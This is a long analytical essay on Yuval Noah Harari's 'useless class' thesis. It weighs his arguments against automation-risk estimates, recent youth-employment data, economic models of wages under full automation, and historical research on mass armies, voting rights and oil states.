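# Harari's "useless class": could AI make most people economically and politically irrelevant?

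## What did Harari mean by the "useless class", and how did he argue for it?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who trained in medieval and military history. He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of humankind, and much of his later writing is about how artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology may affect societies.

Harari uses "useless class" to mean people whom AI might leave with nothing to offer an employer or a state. He defined it most clearly in a speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, Harari (2020) described people who are "useless from the viewpoint of the economic and political system", but not useless to their friends and family. A good father and loved neighbour could still belong to the class, because membership depends only on whether anyone with money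 or power needs something from him.

The useless class also differs from the unemployed. An unemployed person could do work that some employer would gain by hiring her for, but she has not found that employer yet. An unemployable person has no vacancy to wait for, because she cannot do any job better or more cheaply than a machine can. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from his book *Homo Deus*, defines the class by this second condition. At Davos he contrasted it with exploitation, the older grievance of working people. Harari thinks it much worse to be irrelevant than exploited, since a badly paid factory worker at least has an employer who would lose money if he stopped turning up.

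### From "superfluous people" to a class

Harari described the idea a little before he named it. *Death Is Optional* (Harari and Kahneman, 2015), his March 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, refers to "superfluous" and "useless" people but not yet to a class. Kahneman remarked that as a graduate student, more than 50 years earlier, he had worried about computers displacing people, and that it had not been a serious problem then. Harari granted the point and compared such warnings to the boy who cried wolf, but replied that the wolf gets closer with every generation.

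The term comes from *Homo Deus*, which appeared in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in September 2016. In the book, Harari argues that AI may create an "unworking class", just as industrialisation created the urban working class. His wording was harsher than at Davos, describing people without economic, political or even artistic value, who add nothing to the prosperity, power and glory of society. At Davos he softened this a good deal by exempting the viewpoint of friends and family, but the qualification was not new. In a History News Network press report, apparently from May 2016, he already speaks of people who lack value from the viewpoint of economic and political systems.

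Harari followed with two essays in 2017. In *The Guardian*, he asked how people would find meaning without work. Chen (2017), in *Does Work Give Our Lives Meaning?*, read that essay as a case for not worrying too much. In *Reboot for the AI revolution*, published in *Nature*, Harari (2017) called for new economic, social and educational systems as AI puts many people out of work.

Harari gave his fullest account of the argument about jobs in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018), published in *The Atlantic* around the same time as his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. He tentatively dated the useless class to 2050 and added a new cause. Besides a shortage of jobs and a lack of relevant education, he now blamed "insufficient mental stamina to continue learning new skills". In *Homo Deus* he had already doubted that most people could keep reinventing themselves, but he had emphasized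 what algorithms can do. If enough people give up before their third or fourth retraining, a useless class could form even in an economy that still has vacancies.

By Davos the class had become "global", and Harari was as worried about the gap between countries as about the gap between classes.

### Could a machine do everything a worker does?

Harari calls it wishful thinking to assume, as many people do, that humans will always keep some ability that no machine can have. He argues that every animal, including *Homo sapiens*, is an assemblage of organic algorithms, meaning step-by-step procedures that natural selection has shaped over millions of years. The result of a calculation does not depend on what the calculator is made of, so two beads and two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic. He concludes that a machine could in principle work out anything a brain can, as well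 or better.

Harari presents this as the current scientific answer, but both premises are philosophical. Biologists can show that brains evolved, but the claim that brains run algorithms is a theory about the mind, called computationalism, that many philosophers reject. The premise about materials, known as substrate independence, is hard to deny for sums on an abacus, but extending it to everything a person does at work requires accepting computationalism too.

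Even if one accepts this argument, it rules out only the claim that machines will never be able to do what humans do. It gives no date and doesn't account for cost. A task that silicon could perform in principle may stay with humans for a century if the machine is too expensive. Harari himself makes this allowance for archaeologists. Drawing on estimates that the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published in 2013, he counts archaeologists as safe, partly because their work yields too little profit for anyone to bother automating it.

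Harari uses failed predictions to argue that machines may soon do things people said they never would. Experts used to cite face recognition as something that babies manage easily and computers cannot. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave truck driving as an example of a job that nobody could automate in the foreseeable future, and ten years later Google and Tesla were working on automating it. Two examples don't establish a rate of progress, but they are empirical evidence against confident claims about what machines will never do.

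Harari made a better argument in his conversation with Kahneman, one that doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. Until recently, only conscious beings could do things that take intelligence, such as playing chess, driving a car or diagnosing a disease. Computers can be intelligent without being conscious, and Harari said the economy needs only the intelligence. He guessed that computers might take 500 years to become conscious, if they ever do, but could equal or overtake human intelligence in particular tasks very quickly.

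That sentence makes two claims. The first, that intelligence can exist without consciousness, is philosophical, and someone who believes that real understanding requires experience will dispute it. The second, that employers need only intelligence, is an empirical claim about what they pay for. Harari illustrates it with a taxi driver, who is far more complex than a self-driving car and can do many things the car cannot, though the passenger only wants to get from A to B quickly and cheaply.

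If that is right, Harari's economic argument doesn't need the claim that organisms are algorithms. A machine that provides the same ride can replace a driver whether or not the driver's mind is an algorithm. So although the philosophy in *Homo Deus* is fairly crude, that alone is not a reason to reject the economics.

### What employers pay for

Harari argues that a taxi driver is easy to replace because the job is narrow. A robotic hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points from flint, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth, coordinate a charge with a dozen other hunters and bandage wounds with medicinal herbs, and nobody knows how to build one. A taxi driver or a cardiologist does far fewer things, and thousands of years of specialisation have made most other people's work narrower too. In *Homo Deus*, Harari claims that 99 percent of human abilities are redundant in most modern jobs,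 though this is more a figure of speech than a measurement.

The premise is empirical and easy to overstate. Besides driving, taxi drivers lift suitcases, deal with drunks and notice when a passenger is ill. An employer who replaces the driver may be able to drop those tasks or give them to someone else, or may discover only afterwards that customers were paying for them. It is hard to predict from a job title which will happen.

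Specialisation explains how machines could take existing jobs, but not why people can't move on to new ones, as they did after every earlier wave of mechanisation. Harari argues that older machines competed with people mainly in manual work, and people moved into cognitive work. AI competes in cognitive work too, and nobody knows of a third kind of skill in which humans will always have an edge.

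Emotional skill is the obvious candidate for a third kind of skill. In *Homo Deus*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York that shares its title with his book, Harari (2017) warned of mass job loss. An IT manager in the audience then asked whether psychological jobs might grow instead. Harari replied that reading emotions is a matter of recognising patterns in a voice, a face and a posture, and that computers are getting very good at it. He added that a machine with a biometric sensor can also follow blood pressure and brain activity, which no therapist can see. On this view, emotional skill is another cognitive skill. He makes the same argument about art, which he traces to organic algorithms that recognise mathematical patterns.

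This argument seems too quick, because Harari's division into manual and cognitive abilities covers what workers can do but leaves out what customers want. A machine may well become better than a nurse at recognising that a patient is frightened. But some patients also want a person to sit with them, and no improvement in the machine's ability would satisfy that wish. Such preferences might not support very many jobs, though.

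Harari also thinks machines would win because of two abilities he calls connectivity and updatability. Two human drivers who meet at a junction can misread each other and collide, whereas two self-driving cars could act as parts of a single algorithm. If the World Health Organization identifies a new disease, it cannot update every human doctor at once, but it could update billions of AI doctors within a split second. He concludes that in some lines of work it might make sense to replace all the humans, even if some of them still do the job better than the machines.

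An excellent doctor may outperform any single AI doctor and still lose her job, because the hospital is choosing between a staff of human doctors and a network of AI doctors. This argument rests on an empirical premise about engineering. The network's advantage also carries a risk, because a faulty update would reach every patient just as fast as a good one.

### The fifty-year-old truck driver

Harari accepts that new jobs will appear. In the *Atlantic* essay, he expects human intelligence to far exceed computer intelligence in many fields for at least a few more decades. He also thinks many new jobs will go to teams of humans and AI, although he uses chess to warn that such teams may not last. But he doubts whether people who lose the old jobs can adjust quickly enough to get the new ones, and he usually illustrates this with a story.

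At Davos, Harari gave the example of a 50-year-old truck driver who has just lost his job to a self-driving vehicle. There is work in designing software or teaching yoga to engineers, but Harari asked how the driver would become a software engineer or a yoga teacher.

The first problem is that displaced workers would have to make a bigger jump than in the past. In the Carnegie talk, Harari pointed out that when machines took over farm work in the 20th century, labourers went to car factories in Detroit, and when machines took over factory work, workers went to the checkouts at Walmart. Each time, they left one low-skill job for another. Moving from driving a truck or working a checkout to a job at a software company is a different kind of change, and he thought it very likely that most of the unemployed would fail to make it even if the jobs existed.

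Computers also keep improving while the driver retrains. If he needs three years to learn to program, Harari sees no guarantee that humans will still program better than computers when he finishes, and new jobs don't help him if computers do them better.

The driver would also have to retrain more than once. Harari expects a "cascade of ever bigger disruptions" rather than a single upheaval after which the job market settles down, because AI is nowhere near its full potential. In *Homo Deus* he suggests that a worker who has retrained might have to do so again within another decade. At that pace, the driver would start over at 50 and again at 60, and someone who starts work at 25 would face three or four such changes before retirement. Harari wants governments to build re-education systems for adults on the scale of the 20th century's school systems, but he doubts that even this would be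 enough, because change is stressful and people may not have the stamina for so much of it.

In the yoga half of the example, the job exists, but the driver's own body and temperament keep him out of it, as perhaps does the limited number of engineers who want lessons. Nothing in the story implies that a machine teaches yoga better than a person. His misfortune is real, but he isn't unemployable in the strict sense, which would mean that no job remains that a human can do better or more cheaply than a machine.

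The difference matters because the driver's 15-year-old daughter can study software or yoga from the start. If the speed of adjustment were the only problem, the useless class would grow old and retire, and her generation would fill the new jobs. For the class to last, either machines must outdo humans in the new jobs too, which depends on Harari's claims about algorithms and skills, or the waves of change must come so fast that the daughter falls behind as her father did.

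In *Informing our future*, an extract from *21 Lessons*, Harari (2018) compares parents today with parents in China in 1018. The Chinese parents could not know whether the Song Empire would survive until 1050, but they could be sure that people would still plant rice, weave silk and read the Confucian classics, so they knew what to teach their children. Parents today have no such assurance about 2050.

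Harari worried least about rich countries with strong welfare states. He thought that if Sweden lost millions of jobs, its government would tax the big companies and pay something like a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. But if machines made textiles more cheaply in the United States, millions of textile workers in Bangladesh would lose their livelihoods, and he considered it a fantasy to expect the US government to tax Google and Amazon to support them.

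Harari's political argument is that people with no economic or military usefulness will have no political power either, because elites and states lose their incentive to invest in them. In the *Atlantic* essay, he adds that the technologies that make billions of people economically irrelevant might also make them easier to monitor and control.

### How firmly did he predict it?

Harari has repeatedly denied that he is making a prediction. He told Kahneman that he was trying to do the opposite, to widen the range of futures that people consider. Richard Smith, a former editor of *The BMJ*, heard him launch the English edition of *Homo Deus* in London in 2016. Smith's *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* reported that Harari saw the two classes "as a distant possibility". Harari told the Carnegie audience that his scenarios were "not forecasts", and the Davos audience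 that they were not a prophecy.

Harari makes these disclaimers because nobody knows what the job market will look like in 30 years and because people can choose how to use technology. Technology is never deterministic, he says, and fascist, communist and liberal states all used the same industrial machinery. In the Carnegie talk he showed a photograph of East Asia at night, with South Korea bright and North Korea dark, although both countries have known about electricity for equally long. When Worrall (2018), in *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, asked whether he was a pessimist, he answered that things could get much worse but need not, because human action had already reduced famine, plague and violence. In London, his favourite precedent was the nuclear war that clever people expected in the 1950s, which never happened.

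Harari's appeal to choice is weaker here than it sounds. The Swedes in his example are safe because their state would look after them, but they would still have no work that anyone needs. Political choices in that example determine how a society treats people after machines have overtaken them, and do little to stop that from happening.

Harari hedges the outcome but states many of his premises flatly. He calls a permanent human advantage "just wishful thinking" and says automation "will soon eliminate millions upon millions of jobs". He never gives the scenario a probability, which makes it hard to test. Neither a good year for employment nor a round of layoffs would settle whether he is right, so a test has to examine his premises. The only prediction he told the Carnegie audience he would stand behind was the much safer one that AI will fundamentally change the job market in the 21st century.

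## Would AI leave most people without work that pays?

Harari's main statistic comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of computerisation. They also scored individual occupations, rating archaeologists as safe. In *Homo Deus*, Harari turned these scores into forecasts for 2033, giving telemarketers a 99 percent probability of losing their jobs to algorithms by then, cashiers 97 percent and bus drivers 89 percent.

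Frey and Osborne measured only whether machines could do a job. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt most sure about and labelled each one 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could perform all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. Then they trained a statistical model on nine traits of those jobs, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score 702 occupations. They counted any score above 0.7 as high risk.

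The 97 percent for cashiers is therefore the model's estimate of how likely cashiers are to belong with the jobs that the researchers had marked as automatable. The model reproduced the researchers' labels well, but this shows only that their judgments were consistent. Frey and Osborne gave the time frame as an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They also wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because that also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance.

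Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Using a survey of what individual workers do, they found only 9 percent of US jobs at high risk, the same as the average across 21 rich countries. Frey and Osborne had put the risk for bookkeeping clerks at 98 percent, but only 24 percent of these clerks, and 4 percent of retail salespeople, work without any group work or face-to-face contact.

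The 9 percent estimate is not an independent check, though, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores. They estimated how those scores vary with workers' tasks, which pulled the extreme scores towards the middle and left far fewer jobs above the 70 percent cut-off. They also counted face-to-face work as hard to automate, which was a safer assumption in 2016 than it is now.

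Neither number is much evidence for or against a useless class. If 47 percent of jobs disappeared but people did the new ones better than machines, nobody would be unemployable. Harari acknowledges this when he writes that the crucial problem is creating "new jobs that humans perform better than algorithms".

### More work, but for whom?

Economists usually answer fears of technological unemployment (machines replacing labour faster than new work appears) by pointing out that the amount of work is not fixed. When a machine makes something cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and somebody has to supply what they buy. The labour economist David Autor, in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), gives the example of cash machines. Their number in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet the country had slightly more bank tellers in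 2010 than in 1980. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time selling services.

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how automation displaces workers from old tasks, while new tasks in which people have an advantage bring workers back. The new tasks are not guaranteed to offset the displacement. They found that over the previous three decades in the United States, displacement had sped up and the creation of new tasks had slowed. Acemoglu sees little sign of mass displacement by AI yet. He noted that employment in customer service had barely moved in recent years, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*.

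The journalist Ezra Klein pressed Harari on this history in an interview, *Yuval Harari on why humans won't dominate Earth in 300 years* (Klein, 2017). A huge proportion of Americans farmed in 1900, and very few did by 2000. Many of their descendants do things, like making podcasts, that the world needs less than it needs food. Klein doubted that people would run out of ways to be valuable to each other, because they decide for themselves what has value. He gave the example of old wine, which people have convinced themselves can be worth a thousand dollars.

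Harari returned to his point about the missing third kind of skill. He has the stronger argument about the history. Farm workers could move to factories because a tractor cannot assemble a car. If a machine can learn each new task as soon as it appears, and do it more cheaply than a person, new tasks only create more work for machines. Klein's point about value is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what people would pay for, and therefore on wages.

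### What a person could earn if machines did everything better

Being worse than a machine at everything does not automatically put a person out of work, because the person can still have a comparative advantage, meaning they can do some task while giving up less other output than the machine would. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 legal briefs or 20 care plans for patients, and a person can write one of either. A care plan takes the machine three minutes, in which it could have written five briefs, whereas the person gives up only one brief. If there is more work than machine time, the person should write care plans.

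The machine's rent limits her pay. If it rents for $10 an hour, it produces care plans at 50 cents each, so nobody will pay her more than 50 cents for a plan that takes her an hour. If machines are so scarce that the rent rises to $1,000, she can earn up to $50 for the same plan. She is no better at her job, but machine time has become more valuable.

So in theory there is always some work for her, but it may not pay enough to live on. Cheap machines would make many goods cheap, so her 50 cents might buy more than it does today. But she would still need food and a home, which take land and energy that owners of machines may also want. Hiring her also has costs that the example leaves out. If checking her care plan costs the clinic more than 50 cents, it won't hire her even if she works for nothing.

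Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a model of an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. In the example, that is the rent on three minutes of machine time. People may keep working, but because computing power keeps growing while the length of a person's working day is limited, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls towards zero.

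Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), model how AI might leave most people without work that pays. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a human can. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If machines take over tasks slowly enough, people always have work to do, and wages may rise forever as capital grows. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they can start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. Wages can also rise for some time before they collapse, so a few years of good pay would be poor evidence that no collapse is coming.

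Both models assume that machines can do everything customers pay for, and Klein's objection challenges that assumption. He said he could have a computer teach him yoga but doesn't, and that students could just read the books but like having teachers. The 50-cent ceiling does not apply to jobs like these, because the customer wants a lesson from a person.

Whether such jobs could support most people depends on how much everyone spends on them. Suppose workers now get half of national income, and full automation leaves them with only the 5 percent that customers spend on human company and human craft. If the economy has meanwhile grown tenfold, that 5 percent is as much money as the half was. Average pay could therefore stay decent even if workers received a tiny share of income. These numbers are invented, and the average could hide wide inequality. A few admired teachers and performers might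 take most of the money, and people may not be willing to pay for the company of Harari's truck driver.

### Chess, mathematics and human-AI teams

Harari uses chess to support his warning that human-AI teams may not last, in a passage that *A New Useless Class?* (Collins, 2018) quotes. For several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human with a computer played better than a computer alone. In December 2017, Google's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, which had won a computer chess championship the year before. AlphaZero had taught itself chess in four hours. It won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Harari wrote that computers had become so good at chess that human partners had lost their value.

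In the match, one program beat another with no human partner on either side, so the result cannot show whether a human partner still adds anything. To find out, someone would have to compare AlphaZero alone with AlphaZero plus a strong player.

Collins also doubted the teams because very few people could ever have been useful partners. Kasparov didn't lose a match to a computer until 1997, but by then chess computers had been better than most people for decades. Collins also thought most of the evidence, which he admitted was underdeveloped, suggested that a human given an algorithm is more likely to worsen its performance than improve it.

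Later research mostly supports Harari. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two alone. Working with AI helped when the person was better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Teams did better at creating content than at making decisions. If this pattern holds at work, human partners will become less useful as AI improves, as Harari feared, although the chess match he cited was the wrong evidence for it.

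Chess also offers evidence against Harari's argument. Any professional player would lose to a program on a phone, yet professional players still exist because spectators want to watch a contest between people, although the game supports only a small number of them.

Harari was too cautious about timing in 2018, when he expected humans to stay in the lead for a few more decades. He told The New York Times in *Watch Out Workers, Algorithms Are Coming to Replace You* (2018) that it might take 50 years but that "ultimately nothing is safe". Frey and Osborne had also thought scientific jobs fairly secure, and they cited mathematicians, who develop new principles, as an example of the creativity that machines lacked.

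In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The human in this human-AI team mattered less as the work went on. Mathematicians also teach and decide which problems are worth solving, so one proof doesn't make the profession obsolete. But it is much harder than it was in 2018 to answer Harari by saying that creative or abstract work is safe from AI.

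### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how many of a job's tasks current AI can perform or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is now 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three. Older workers show no comparable gap.

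Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent over the same period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job displacement. Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but they are not firing more of them than before. The losses appear mainly where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

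It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates. In one of their comparisons, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI falls 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. After they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree, the difference shrinks to about 9 points and is only marginally significant. Education could explain some of the difference instead of AI, or AI could have more effect in occupations with many graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and employment trends in exposed and unexposed jobs already differed somewhat before ChatGPT.

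Even if AI caused the whole gap, the study would not show that anyone is unemployable. Employment of young people grew in less exposed jobs, though not by enough to make up for the losses, and payroll records don't track what happens to applicants no firm hires. The pattern also doesn't fit Harari's favourite example, the 50-year-old driver who cannot start again, because workers over 50 show no comparable gap. The people having trouble are young workers, who were supposed to have time to learn the new jobs. If firms stop training beginners, it is not obvious where young people would get the experience that still protects older workers.

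French researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that since the end of 2022, firms have cut permanent hires of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. This suggests that the labour market has become harder to enter, which is a real problem for young people but far from creating a permanent class of people whom no employer needs.

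The link between AI and falling youth hiring looks even weaker in Canada. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported that a Statistics Canada study had found little connection between the two, and Head Topics added that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little AI exposure. An earlier analysis by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette, summarised in Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations at every level of AI exposure. Growth was generally weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, whereas in the American data exposed jobs are more likely to require one. A weak economy can also reduce youth hiring, so a decline is poor evidence for Harari's claim unless it is clearly worse in exposed jobs.

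All these studies cover a period in which many firms had hardly begun to use AI. The French Treasury concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect on jobs, partly because adoption remains modest. Stable employment figures are therefore weak evidence about an economy in which firms use AI for everything it can do, though they are stronger evidence against the idea that a useless class has already begun to form.

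Labor's share of income is the figure that best fits Harari's story. US employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Restrepo's model implies a falling share. But the share was already lower at the start of this decade than in 1970, and it can fall while wages rise, as long as profits rise faster. A falling share also doesn't show whether employers no longer need workers or still need them but can pay them less.

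## Would people who lose their economic value also lose their political power?

Harari thinks that if AI leaves most people without paid work, they will lose their political power too. He made the case most fully in a *Guardian* essay of 24 May 2017, which Madan's *We can witness the most unequal societies in history* reproduces. Industrial economies needed masses of workers and industrial armies needed masses of soldiers, so governments, even dictatorships, spent heavily on the health, schooling and welfare of ordinary people. Harari thinks this is a large part of why inequality between classes, races and genders shrank in the 20th century. The best armies now rely on a fairly small number of professionals with drones and cyber-weapons, so he considers most people "militarily useless" already. If AI also makes most workers unnecessary, governments will lose at least some of their incentive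 to look after them.

In a 2015 conversation with Kahneman, Harari used medicine as his example. He warned that future treatments might not reach almost everyone as vaccines and antibiotics eventually did, though many people expect them to. In the 20th century, he argued, every person had value as a soldier and a worker. A state with no use for the masses might let medicine become a way of upgrading the rich.

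### Did states help people because they needed them?

The military part of this history holds up well, since technology created the mass army and later made it less useful, much as Harari assumes. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved because its food had to come by wagon or from nearby farms. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and shrank after about 1970, as missiles made it possible to hit distant targets precisely. The French Revolution, which political scientists often credit with creating the mass army, made little difference across these countries.

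It is harder to show that mass armies made states generous. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that once states relied on conscripts, elites had to give people a reason to fight, so they provided public services and took less for themselves (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) compared countries that fought in the First World War with countries that stayed out, and found that mass mobilisation was associated with a notable rise in taxes on the rich. Without a war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing governments were systematically associated with large increases. That supports Harari and suggests that the vote alone may not be enough to protect the poor.

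But Scheve and Stasavage give a different reason from Harari's. Many people thought it fair that rich men should give up some of their money if poor men had to risk their lives. This was compensation for a sacrifice, whereas Harari describes an investment in future soldiers. The argument lost force as memories of the wars faded, and supporters of high taxes on the rich found themselves on the defensive, according to *Taxing the Rich*, EuropeNow's review of the two researchers' later book. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) argues that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) points out that comparisons between countries can't isolate why taxes rose.

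Harari doesn't test his argument against welfare spending since the mass army began to decline about half a century ago. Rich countries now spend a larger share of their income on health care and pensions than they did in 1970. He could reply that only half of the incentive had gone, because states still needed workers, but the welfare state survived that loss.

His account of schools is weaker. Paglayan, in *Education or Indoctrination?*, found that states in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars. She argues that frightened elites wanted schools to teach obedience and prevent the next rebellion. She rejects the idea that industrialisation or democracy drove the expansion, according to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025). If she is right, states built schools because they feared the masses, and they could have that reason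 even if they had no wish to employ them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that fear of revolution was also the main reason elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote. Britain extended voting rights in 1832, 1867 and 1884, long before it first introduced conscription in 1916, so a need for conscripts can't explain those reforms. Redistribution followed, and British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927.

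Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains why an elite would give up power when it could just hand out money. The poor can always overthrow the government, but only in some years would enough wealth survive the revolution to make it worthwhile. If those years come once in twenty, the elite can promise money, but everyone knows it will stop paying when the danger passes, so the poor do better to revolt while they can. Giving the poor the vote solves this because they can then set taxes every year. If revolution is a threat almost every year, the elite has to keep paying anyway, so its promises are credible and it can keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

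In this model the poor get concessions because they can revolt, whether or not anyone wants to hire them. That is a problem for Harari, but the model also allows the outcome he fears. In years when a revolt would gain nothing, the elite sets taxes at zero. If surveillance and armed drones made every year like that, a poor majority without the vote would get nothing. A majority that already has the vote is safe in the model, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away. They know that coups happen, but they think it is hard to exclude people who have already formed parties.

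### Strikes and uprisings

In the *Guardian* essay, Harari illustrates economic leverage with British truck, taxi and bus drivers. Each commands a small share of the transport market. They can form unions, and if the government does something they dislike, they can strike and shut down the whole transport system. He then asks readers to imagine the country 30 years later, when every vehicle drives itself and one corporation controls the algorithm. In that scenario, the few billionaires who own the corporation hold the power that thousands of drivers once shared.

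The drivers would lose their leverage no matter how many companies made the software. But the billionaires would gain it only if one company won the whole market and the government allowed it. If five companies competed under a regulator, none of them could stop the country's traffic to get its way. I would therefore treat the drivers' loss, which follows from automation, separately from the billionaires' gain, which depends on competition law.

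Workers have this kind of leverage only when they can stop something that others badly need, so a worker can be useful and still lack it. A drivers' strike hurts everyone within days, while telemarketers could strike for months and few people would object.

In 2015, Kahneman objected to Harari that mass unemployment means social unrest, and that people who cannot work "can still kill people". Harari answered that superfluous people can cause trouble but don't have the power to change much. Peasants in the Middle Ages rebelled and failed, and he thinks successful mass uprisings belong to the 19th and 20th centuries, when having more people won wars. He doubts that a crowd would stand much of a chance against a small force of experts with advanced weapons.

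Medieval peasants are an odd example for him to choose, because the economy depended on them for nearly all its food and they still had little power. If they lacked power because they were badly armed and organised, military strength may matter more than economic value. In that case, automated armies and police forces would be dangerous even in a country where everyone had a job.

Surveillance would make an uprising even harder. In the *Atlantic* essay, Harari describes the West Bank, where Israel monitors phone calls, Facebook posts and journeys. He says surprisingly few soldiers can control about 2.5 million Palestinians there. In October 2017 a labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning". Facebook's software mistranslated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the mistake. Surveillance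 can make people careful even when it is as inaccurate as this.

Harari concludes that irrelevance is much harder to fight than exploitation, and suggests that many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 sensed this. Unlike the revolutionaries of Russia, China and Cuba, who were vital to the economy but had no political power, these voters still had political power but feared for their economic worth. They won both votes, so if Harari is right about them, political power can outlast economic security, at least for a while.

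### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without relying on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil producers are the usual example. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, uses them to make a version of Harari's argument. A state funded by taxes on workers benefits from educating them, building roads and running honest courts, while a state funded by oil needs only enough people to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect as oil on a larger scale, because it could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs, and it won't run out.

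Drago and Laine focus on where a state's revenue comes from, which Harari mostly leaves aside. Company taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If that figure rose towards the share that oil states get from oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. They also answer Klein's point that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but unemployed parents couldn't pay for them, and the state would have no economic reason to fund schools.

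But oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument better than Harari's. Drago and Laine reply that such generosity is unstable, and that AI would help rulers spot threats early.

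Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its democracy is very healthy. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and competent civil service Norway had before it found oil. Other established democracies also avoided the damage, according to a study they cite. Nusrat Molla of Princeton's Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment also sees a consensus that strong institutions are needed, but notes that resource wealth tends to weaken them.

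Norway is less reassuring than it looks because its people still work. Oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and the government depends on its people for much of the rest. No existing country shows how a democracy would treat citizens whose work nobody needs.

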